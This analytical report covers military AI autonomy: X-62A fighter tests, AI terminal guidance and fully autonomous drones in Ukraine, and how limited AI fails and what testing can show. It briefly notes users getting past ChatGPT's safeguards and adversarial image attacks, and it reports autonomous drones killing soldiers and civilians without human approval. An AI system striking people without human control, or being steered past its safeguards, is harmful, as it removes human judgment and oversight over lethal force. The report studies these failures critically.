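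Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported that officials withheld the score for "national security" reasons, so the public does not know who won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the program for DARPA, said the aim was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The public evidence supports that claim, at least for flights with safety pilots on board. It does not establish that an AI can beat a good pilot in real aircraft, though the 2020 trials make this plausible.

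Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes flights in which the company's agent flew the X-62A to evade a missile. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School designed the scenario, and the agent trained within hours on what the company calls billions of simulated missions. The students then flew the agent through more than 100 test points. Lockheed says the agent's skill carried over robustly from simulation to the aircraft, but gives no figure for how often it evaded the missile.

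AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that the missile was simulated. Evading a real one also involves flares, other decoys and electronic jamming (The Aviationist, 2026), so the flights are evidence only about steering.

Until April 2026, the AI agents on the X-62A relied heavily on simulated sensor data. In tests that month, which the Air Force and Lockheed announced in August, the X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft, so it could track a target without radar. Software passed the pod's data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A towards a real T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) gives the same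 figures from the Air Force.

This is a real advance on the 2020 trials, because a sensor can lose its target or mistake something else for it. But 27 successes mean little without the number of attempts, and neither account includes that number or how hard the T-38 tried to get away. A second set of tests, run alongside the intercepts, covered updated software limits meant to stop an agent from going beyond what its operator allows.

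All these flights used the X-62A, and only one X-62A exists. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of several in a program called VENOM. Each has a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The pilot is on the loop, monitoring the agent from the cockpit. DARPA plans to use these jets to test several agents flying together.

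### What the agents leave to people

People chose the task in all of these tests. The 2020 agents always faced a single enemy. Lockheed's agent received the other aircraft's position and speed, but no input that could show whether that aircraft was hostile, lost or full of passengers. A human pilot may have to judge that from radio calls, the other aircraft's behavior and the political situation. None of the published tests required an agent to make that judgment or to decide whether a mission was worth flying.

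Dogfighting agents also can't be expected to handle tasks they haven't trained for, such as escorting a bomber or attacking a radar station. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the X-62A's tests had not yet included real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than air-to-air combat. The intercepts of April 2026 added real sensors. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, the agents probably still belong in the bottom two levels.

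Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, has argued that looking only at the dogfights "misses the point", because the lessons apply to any task an autonomous system might have. He is right about the methods, since engineers can reuse the safety limits, the quick software updates and the habit of checking a simulator against real flights. Skill at dogfighting doesn't transfer in the same way, and each new task needs its own simulator, rewards and flight tests.

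Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who was then managing DARPA's air combat AI program, said in the July announcement that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern war. Two years earlier, he had told reporters that an aircraft flown by machine learning had no way to get a flight certificate. Simpler software already takes the controls in an emergency, for example to pull a jet up before it hits the ground, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can check.

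### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force intends to use this kind of software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters on missions such as airstrikes and reconnaissance. Each human pilot would command a team of CCA but could not steer them all by hand while flying a fighter, so the uncrewed jets have to mostly fly themselves.

The program left the prototype stage in 2026, with General Atomics and Anduril winning the first production contracts in June (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). The Air Force is buying the software that will run the missions under separate contracts (Scanlon, 2026; D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It chose six companies for that work (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). Buying the software separately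 from the aircraft should make it easier to replace a weak agent without replacing the jet.

By the end of July, Anduril's first Ohio-built jet, the Fury, had left the production line and General Atomics had begun building its FQ-42A, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026). The Air Force now wants at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by 2032, more than it had recently planned, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). In October, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that General Atomics had brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help meet the demand.

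In the latest milestone, the test version of General Atomics' jet fired an air-to-air missile from inside its fuselage, Singsit (2026) reported on December 2 in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The launch is evidence that the jet can carry and release the missile, but not that its software can be trusted to choose a target.

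## How much does limited autonomy change results on the battlefield?

Software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target probably makes the drone several times as likely to hit, mainly because jamming the pilot's radio no longer stops it. Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. The exact gain is uncertain because nobody has published a trial of the same drones with and without the software, and drones have also become cheaper, more numerous and longer-ranged. Weapons that choose their own targets have had much less effect on the war so far, although they have reportedly killed soldiers and civilians.

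### Jamming and the last few hundred meters

The usual attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signal with a stronger one. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian units put portable jammers with a reach of about 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment, so a pilot can lose contact with the drone just as it closes in. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the study.

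Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal, Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones, and the link can lag by two or three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometers per hour moves 33 to 50 meters in that time. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, and even highly skilled pilots succeed 30% to 50% of the time.

With a terminal guidance system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck in the video while another flies the drone towards it. If the pilot locks on from outside a jammer's range, the drone keeps flying towards the truck even after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The add-on consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100.

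The software can be very simple. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, follows a moving patch that stands out from its background without classifying what it is chasing, according to a later CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026).

Terminal guidance doesn't help a pilot whose drone never gets within sight of a target. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was putting jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones after launch. Stepanenko (2025) cites the complaint in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a skeptical report from the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank.

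### What software does and what people do

Drones also use software to find their way when jamming blocks satellite navigation. A camera films the ground, and a computer compares the picture with stored images to work out where the drone is. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") points out. But a suitable computer now costs a few hundred dollars, so armies can put one in a drone they expect to lose.

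Recognition software marks possible targets for the operator. CSIS reports that its range in combat has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer, and to two kilometers in ideal conditions. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters. The two accounts may describe different cameras and aircraft, but the gap is a reason to be careful with sellers' figures.

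One Ukrainian software product can label infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers and families both travel in minivans, so an attacker needs to know more than the correct label. Decoys and camouflage can also fool the software, partly because of how developers train it.

According to CSIS, Ukrainian personnel still do most of the preparation and decide whether to attack. One operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone used against targets deep inside Russia, receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and the positions of air defenses. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, but in 2025 the final approach was still mainly manual.

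### What a higher success rate is worth

CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is the most quoted figure on the subject, but the evidence for it is thin. Several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed with it. They knew the battlefield well, but some of them made the systems, and CSIS did not report a count of strikes.

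The study describes the gain as "three to four times", which fits only the top of its 10–20% starting range. Going from 20% to 70–80% multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to 4, but going from 10% multiplies it by 7 to 8. The software would roughly double the success rate of a highly skilled pilot, who already hits 30–50% of the time. So it probably helps beginners most, and they can learn to use it in less than a day.

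The practical value is easiest to see in the number of drones needed. If each drone has a chance *p* of hitting and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Reaching a 90% chance of at least one success takes fifteen drones when *p* is 15% (1 − 0.85^15 = 0.91), but only two when *p* is 75% (1 − 0.25^2 = 0.94). CSIS's interviewees described a similar change, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

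However, attempts are often not independent. A single jammer can defeat all fifteen radio-controlled drones. Guided drones share their software, so whatever confuses one may confuse them all. Suppose fog or new camouflage defeated every guided drone on one day in four, and every drone hit on the other days. The success rate would still be 75%, but sending 20 drones on the same day would give no better chance than sending one. One attempt can also make the next more likely to succeed, for example when a pilot sees why the first drone missed and corrects the second.

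A strike counted as a "success" may also fail to destroy its target. CSIS says the systems hit within a "reasonable" radius, so a guided drone will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

Still, the software could be worth buying even if it works less well than CSIS's interviewees said. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $100, each hit costs about $3,300 at a 15% success rate without the module ($500 / 0.15), compared with $800 at a 75% success rate with it ($600 / 0.75). The module would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15% to just 18%, so an army can have good reason to buy millions of them without knowing how well they work.

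### The skeptics and the year that followed

Neither side had used AI drones at scale when Stepanenko published her report in June 2025. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Ukrainian manufacturer who complained about the cameras had been testing machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting within range of a target and following it if it moved. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armored vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

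Terminal guidance spread quickly after that. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet. She writes that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic AI functions. But the launch figures don't show how often the guidance took over.

Ukraine's best-documented example of limited autonomy is the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometers. A single unnamed defense source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Rozouvan places the targets "inside Russia", but *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research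 institute, describes Hornets hitting supply convoys in Russian-held parts of Ukraine.

RSIS reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. This count can't be divided by the number of Hornets to get a success rate, because the periods differ and it covers only supply vehicles. In the same month, Russia lost more territory in Ukraine than it gained, for the first time in years. RSIS credits the drone campaign with tilting the war in Ukraine's favor. The timing is consistent with that, but front lines move for many reasons, and one month is weak evidence.

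Stepanenko's conclusion is out of date for terminal guidance, which both armies now use on a large scale. It held up better for drones that choose their own targets, which was closer to what she meant by AI. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reported in August that machine vision had until then been used on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The Hornet may be an exception. Its software can detect targets as well as track them, and Rozouvan doesn't specify whether a person approved each one.

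### How much of the gain is due to AI?

The best evidence that jamming was the main problem comes from drones with no AI. From mid-2024, Russia fielded large numbers of FPV drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. The pilot keeps full control through the cable, so there is no radio link to jam. Stepanenko noted that armies have guided weapons by wire for decades. Both sides turned to fiber while machine vision was still unreliable, and Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production.

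| Control | Effect of jamming | Who picks the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Can cut the link at any time | Pilot | Many drones never arrive |
| Fiber-optic cable | None | Pilot | The cable's weight reduces range and payload |
| Radio, then terminal guidance | None after the pilot locks on | Pilot | Software may lose or confuse the target |
| Software alone | No control link to cut | Software, within limits set before launch | Nobody can call it off |

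AI guidance and fiber-optic cable therefore largely solve the same problem, which is jamming. Bondar argues that the software resists jamming about as well as fiber does, without the weight of the cable, which matters more the farther a drone has to fly. AI also helps compensate for the two- or three-second delay on some radio links and for the pilot's lack of skill.

Price and numbers also account for part of the change. The first Molniyas reportedly cost around $300 each, against about $50,000 for a Lancet, so Russia could have bought more than 160 Molniyas for the price of one Lancet. A Molniya with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, a tenth of the price of a Lancet. An army that launches five times as many drones will hit more targets even if each drone is no more accurate.

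The effect of range is harder to separate from that of AI. Hornets can reach trucks on highways far behind the front, where drivers used to be fairly safe from small drones. A pilot would struggle to keep a radio link over that distance, so the extra range would be less useful without onboard guidance. If a better drone triples the success rate and a lower price allows ten times as many launches, hits rise thirtyfold, and there is no correct way to divide that increase between the two changes.

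Some of Ukraine's most damaging attacks relied little on AI during the final approach. The Lyutyi drone, whose final approach is mostly manual, had reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries at the time of CSIS's study.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether AI guided a particular strike. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" at the end of an attack. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, apparently with similar help. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked more like a person was steering.

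Bondar found that Russia gets most of its results from narrow software on cheap aircraft. Russian developers adapt free Western and Chinese models rather than compete with the United States and China to build the most advanced ones. They also depend on ordinary commercial electronics. Of 705 AI-related components identified in Russian drones, more than half came from American companies.

Her clearest contrast is between the Molniya and the products of Kronshtadt, a large Russian drone company. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented a jet that would command a swarm of up to ten small drones. Nobody has found evidence of such a swarm in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Volunteers built the Molniya in garages, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked at the front.

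Bondar concludes that simple, robust AI consistently does better than more ambitious but fragile designs. The comparison supports her, but Kronshtadt also suffered from sanctions, debt and slow procurement, so its failure is weak evidence against ambitious AI. Her sources include more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some used by developers with an interest in making their products look good. She checked them against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

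### Attacks with no person in the loop

The earliest reported case is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters set to destroy everything they met flew towards the front and killed two Russian soldiers. The drones cut their radio link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without anyone's approval, according to the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

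The story is plausible, since the technology existed in 2024, but it describes a single test and its only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who told it to *New Scientist*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

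The software would also have needed little intelligence. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an article calling for a treaty on such weapons, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." By his account, the software had to find people and vehicles but didn't have to tell soldiers from civilians, because the people who picked the area had already made that judgment for everyone in it.

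There is more physical evidence about Russia's V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Bondar thinks it is probably fully autonomous. Her best evidence is that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, but still had a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July had modems for mobile networks, which could have connected them to an operator.

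Without a modem link, an operator can't control a drone after launch, but the drone could be flying to coordinates stored in advance rather than picking its own targets. Bondar's evidence that V2Us pick their own targets comes from reports that the computer runs a trained recognition network and from the drones' behavior. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. However, V2Us still carried modems the following month, so an operator might have redirected the seven drones.

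The evidence that V2Us work as a swarm is weaker still. They have distinctive wing markings and fly in groups of six or seven. Bondar suggests that they use their cameras to recognize one another, but she calls this an inference. Stepanenko described what seems to be the same drone in 2025, when Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six.

Bondar writes that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, but she gives no number in her account of the drone. Later, on July 6, 2026, a different aircraft, a Molniya, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Bondar calling it the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone killed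 civilians. The Insider and Meduza agree on the date and the deaths, but both rely on the same *New York Times* investigation, published on August 24.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage but no antennas for contacting an operator. The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and the code that listed what it should attack. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story. They showed the newspaper's reporters two other drones from the attack, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

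According to the investigators, people sent the drone to that gas station, and its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank once the drone arrived. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". With ordinary terminal guidance, a pilot would have seen the tank on a screen before locking onto it, and might have noticed people nearby.

Ukraine is testing similar systems. Its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that the armed forces were trying out software in occupied Crimea that selects targets by itself. But the country's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. By late August, no deaths from the tests had been reported.

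The drone in Zaporizhzhia never reached the tanks. It failed to get past a building next to the gas station, and nobody had a radio link to steer it away.

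## How do limited AI systems fail, and how much testing shows that one is reliable?

Limited AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those their engineers planned for, when a sensor gives a wrong reading, when the software mistakes one thing for another, or when an opponent tries to deceive them. Testing finds common failures quickly, but proving that a failure is rare takes very many trials. A system that passes 300 tests in a row may still fail once in every 100 uses. In war there are few trials and the enemy keeps changing the conditions, so testing alone can't show that an autonomous weapon is reliable.

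### Conditions the engineers did not plan for

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was traveling at 44 mph, so she was then more than 100 meters ahead, and it could have stopped in less than half that distance. The software did not brake for her, and the safety driver was watching television on her phone.

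The software used each object's type and past movement to predict where it would go. It classified the woman first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. The engineers had also given pedestrians a likely destination only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. The software could still have predicted her path if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian.

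Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions it is used in. In Tempe, at least part of the mismatch came from rules that engineers had written rather than from the training data, but the effect was the same. People cross roads in the wrong place every day, but the software handled this badly because its makers had not properly planned for it.

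### A wrong reading from one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved much simpler automation. Boeing had added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle, and it took that angle from a single sensor.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings because someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a similar false reading contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

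MCAS could not detect that the reading made no sense. It did not compare the sensor with a second one, and the alert meant to warn the pilots when the two sensors disagreed was not working.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several missed warnings. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". In 2015, an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The next year, another employee assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data was faulty, but it did not shut down in either crash.

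The software was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. They include the lack of any guidance on MCAS in the flight manuals, poor maintenance records and the crew's difficulty handling many alerts at once.

Boeing responded by making MCAS use two sensors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the arithmetic for this kind of backup. If two parts each fail once in *n* uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in *n*² uses. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 flights would fail together once in a million. But a faulty repair procedure or ice can affect both at once, which makes joint failures much more frequent. A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. With three, the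 majority reading can overrule a bad one, as with Skinner's three pigeons.

### Mistaken identity and base rates

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. One was a British Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no response. The radar track met every criterion for a missile, so the crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

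The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the cause was a combination of the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, the Patriot's wide criteria for classifying targets as anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

The Patriot's software did not account for how unlikely an enemy missile was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days, against nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one in 20,000 friendly flights but 18% of the 11 targets that the Patriots fired at. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

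When real targets are rare, a system with a low error rate can still be wrong about a large share of the targets it reports. Suppose a drone's recognition software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military targets. If it finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles, it will flag 19 targets and about 20 vehicles that are not targets.

| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged |
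|---|---|---|
| 20 targets | 19 | 1 |
| 980 other vehicles | About 20 | About 960 |

The software flags about 39 of the 1,000 vehicles, and about half of those flagged are not targets. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, because it labels about 979 of the 1,000 correctly.

The share of targets among all the vehicles is the base rate. If it is *b*, the share of flags that are correct is

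0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)).

If software that flags vehicles as targets is right 98% of the time in an armored column where half the vehicles are targets, the same software will be right only 9% of the time on a road where 2 vehicles in 1,000 are. Testing it on a range stocked with tanks will therefore make its flags look far more reliable than they would be on a busy road.

Engineers can make the software flag fewer vehicles, but it will then miss more real targets. Uber faced the same trade-off. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software wait one second before any emergency braking. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the wait used up most of that time.

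### Inputs that an opponent has altered

An opponent can also change what a system's sensors receive so that the system gives the wrong answer. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe experiments in which image-recognition programs failed after researchers changed as little as one pixel in an image. People often can't see the change.

One explanation is that these programs rely partly on patterns that people don't notice. The patterns help to identify objects, so a program that depends on them can score well on ordinary tests. But an opponent can alter them without changing how the picture looks to a person. Engineers can train a program to ignore these patterns, though this makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

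The evidence for this problem comes mostly from laboratories, whereas the evidence on Uber, Boeing and the Patriot came from accident investigations. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed a public database of 92 AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. That is weak reassurance for a military user, because an enemy army has a strong reason to attack a weapon, while few people have a reason to attack civilian software with altered images. Armies already use camouflage and decoys for the same purpose, though these are cruder.

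Deception also undermines ordinary testing. A picture that fools the software might turn up once in a million random images, so a test with 10,000 images would almost certainly miss it, but an opponent who finds it can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### What a perfect record proves

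Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

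*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length. So 300 failure-free trials support a claim that the rate is below 1%, while a claim that it is below one in a million takes 3 million failure-free trials.

The best-known use of this reasoning is a 2016 report on self-driving cars from the research organization RAND. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need

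3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a single death. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much easier to test because they are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Measuring the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

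Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were driving about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months. But Waymo's cars are covering those miles after release, on roads shared with the public, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds.

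The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same (Strigini, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Developers update AI systems constantly, as the X-62A's team did during its flight tests. A strict tester would restart the count after every change. In practice, engineers carry some confidence over from one version to the next, which is often reasonable but depends on their judgment that the change did no harm.

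A high total mileage can hide a weakness in one situation. NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses only after the cars had driven more than 100 million miles. If one mile in 10,000 includes a stopped school bus, 100 million miles include 10,000 such encounters. Even a perfect record would only show that the cars fail in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 encounters.

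According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

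The update may still have made a difference, since the fleet was driving more miles and school districts were watching more closely. At least one later incident also involved a human mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car in Austin stopped for a bus in January and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles.

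### Why war is harder to test than driving

A robotaxi company can collect millions of miles of ordinary driving in a week, but armies rarely get so many realistic trials. The Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in the whole 2003 campaign. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Even if all nine succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 28%. (For so few trials, the rule of three is too rough, so this figure comes from solving the original equation exactly.)

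Recent tests of AI in fighter aircraft have also been small. The safety program Guardrails passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A, but that count alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. Even if none of the 27 AI-controlled intercepts of April 2026 failed, the failure rate could still be about 10%.

These figures are too pessimistic as estimates, because engineers also know how the aircraft works and have tested the software in simulation. But the figures fairly measure how much evidence the flights alone provide.

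The enemy also deliberately changes the conditions. In Ukraine, each side moves its jammers, changes its camouflage and studies the drones it captures, so a success rate measured last spring may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem for self-driving cars. An old safety record could stop being valid because other drivers may slowly adapt to the cars, for example by driving more aggressively around them, though they aren't usually trying to cause crashes.

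War can also differ from what a system's designers prepared for. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot worked largely automatically, and that its operators had learned to trust it, because its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries mostly encountered friendly aircraft. This was also a kind of distribution shift, even though the Patriot used fixed criteria.

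Armies also learn less from their mistakes than car companies do. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had sensor records, video from inside the car and the driver's phone records. After a drone strike behind enemy lines, the attacker may never find out who was in the vehicle. A failure found in testing can still reach the battlefield. Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises before 2003, and the Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Russia kept developing the V2U drone despite civilian casualties.

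Tests of one system also miss chain reactions between several systems.

### What engineers do besides testing

Since testing has these limits, engineers also try to make failures less likely or less harmful.

The simplest method is to restrict a system to conditions in which it is known to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on roads the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The Tempe crash happened within these limits, which allowed driving at night and did not address people crossing away from a crosswalk.

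Restrictions are useful because a company can tighten them within hours. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road on April 20, 2026, detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. That same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In another recall, NHTSA reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed. But engineers can only exclude dangers they have thought of, and Waymo added the flood restriction after a car had already driven onto a flooded road.

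A military user can restrict a weapon to an area where almost every vehicle is a target, which also improves the base rate. But civilians may enter the area, and the enemy may fight somewhere else.

Simulation gives engineers many more trials. Lockheed Martin says its missile-evasion agent trained on billions of simulated missions. If an agent completed a billion without failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 3 in a billion, but only inside the simulator. The Delft racing drone finished about 90% of its simulated runs and five of seven real ones. Seven flights are too few to prove that the real success rate was lower, since a drone with a 90% success rate would finish five or fewer of seven flights about 15% of the time. Some of the crashes had causes that the simulator left out, which is better evidence of its limits.

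Engineers can also add a separate program that takes over when the main one is about to break a limit, as Guardrails does. By contrast, Uber switched off its Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

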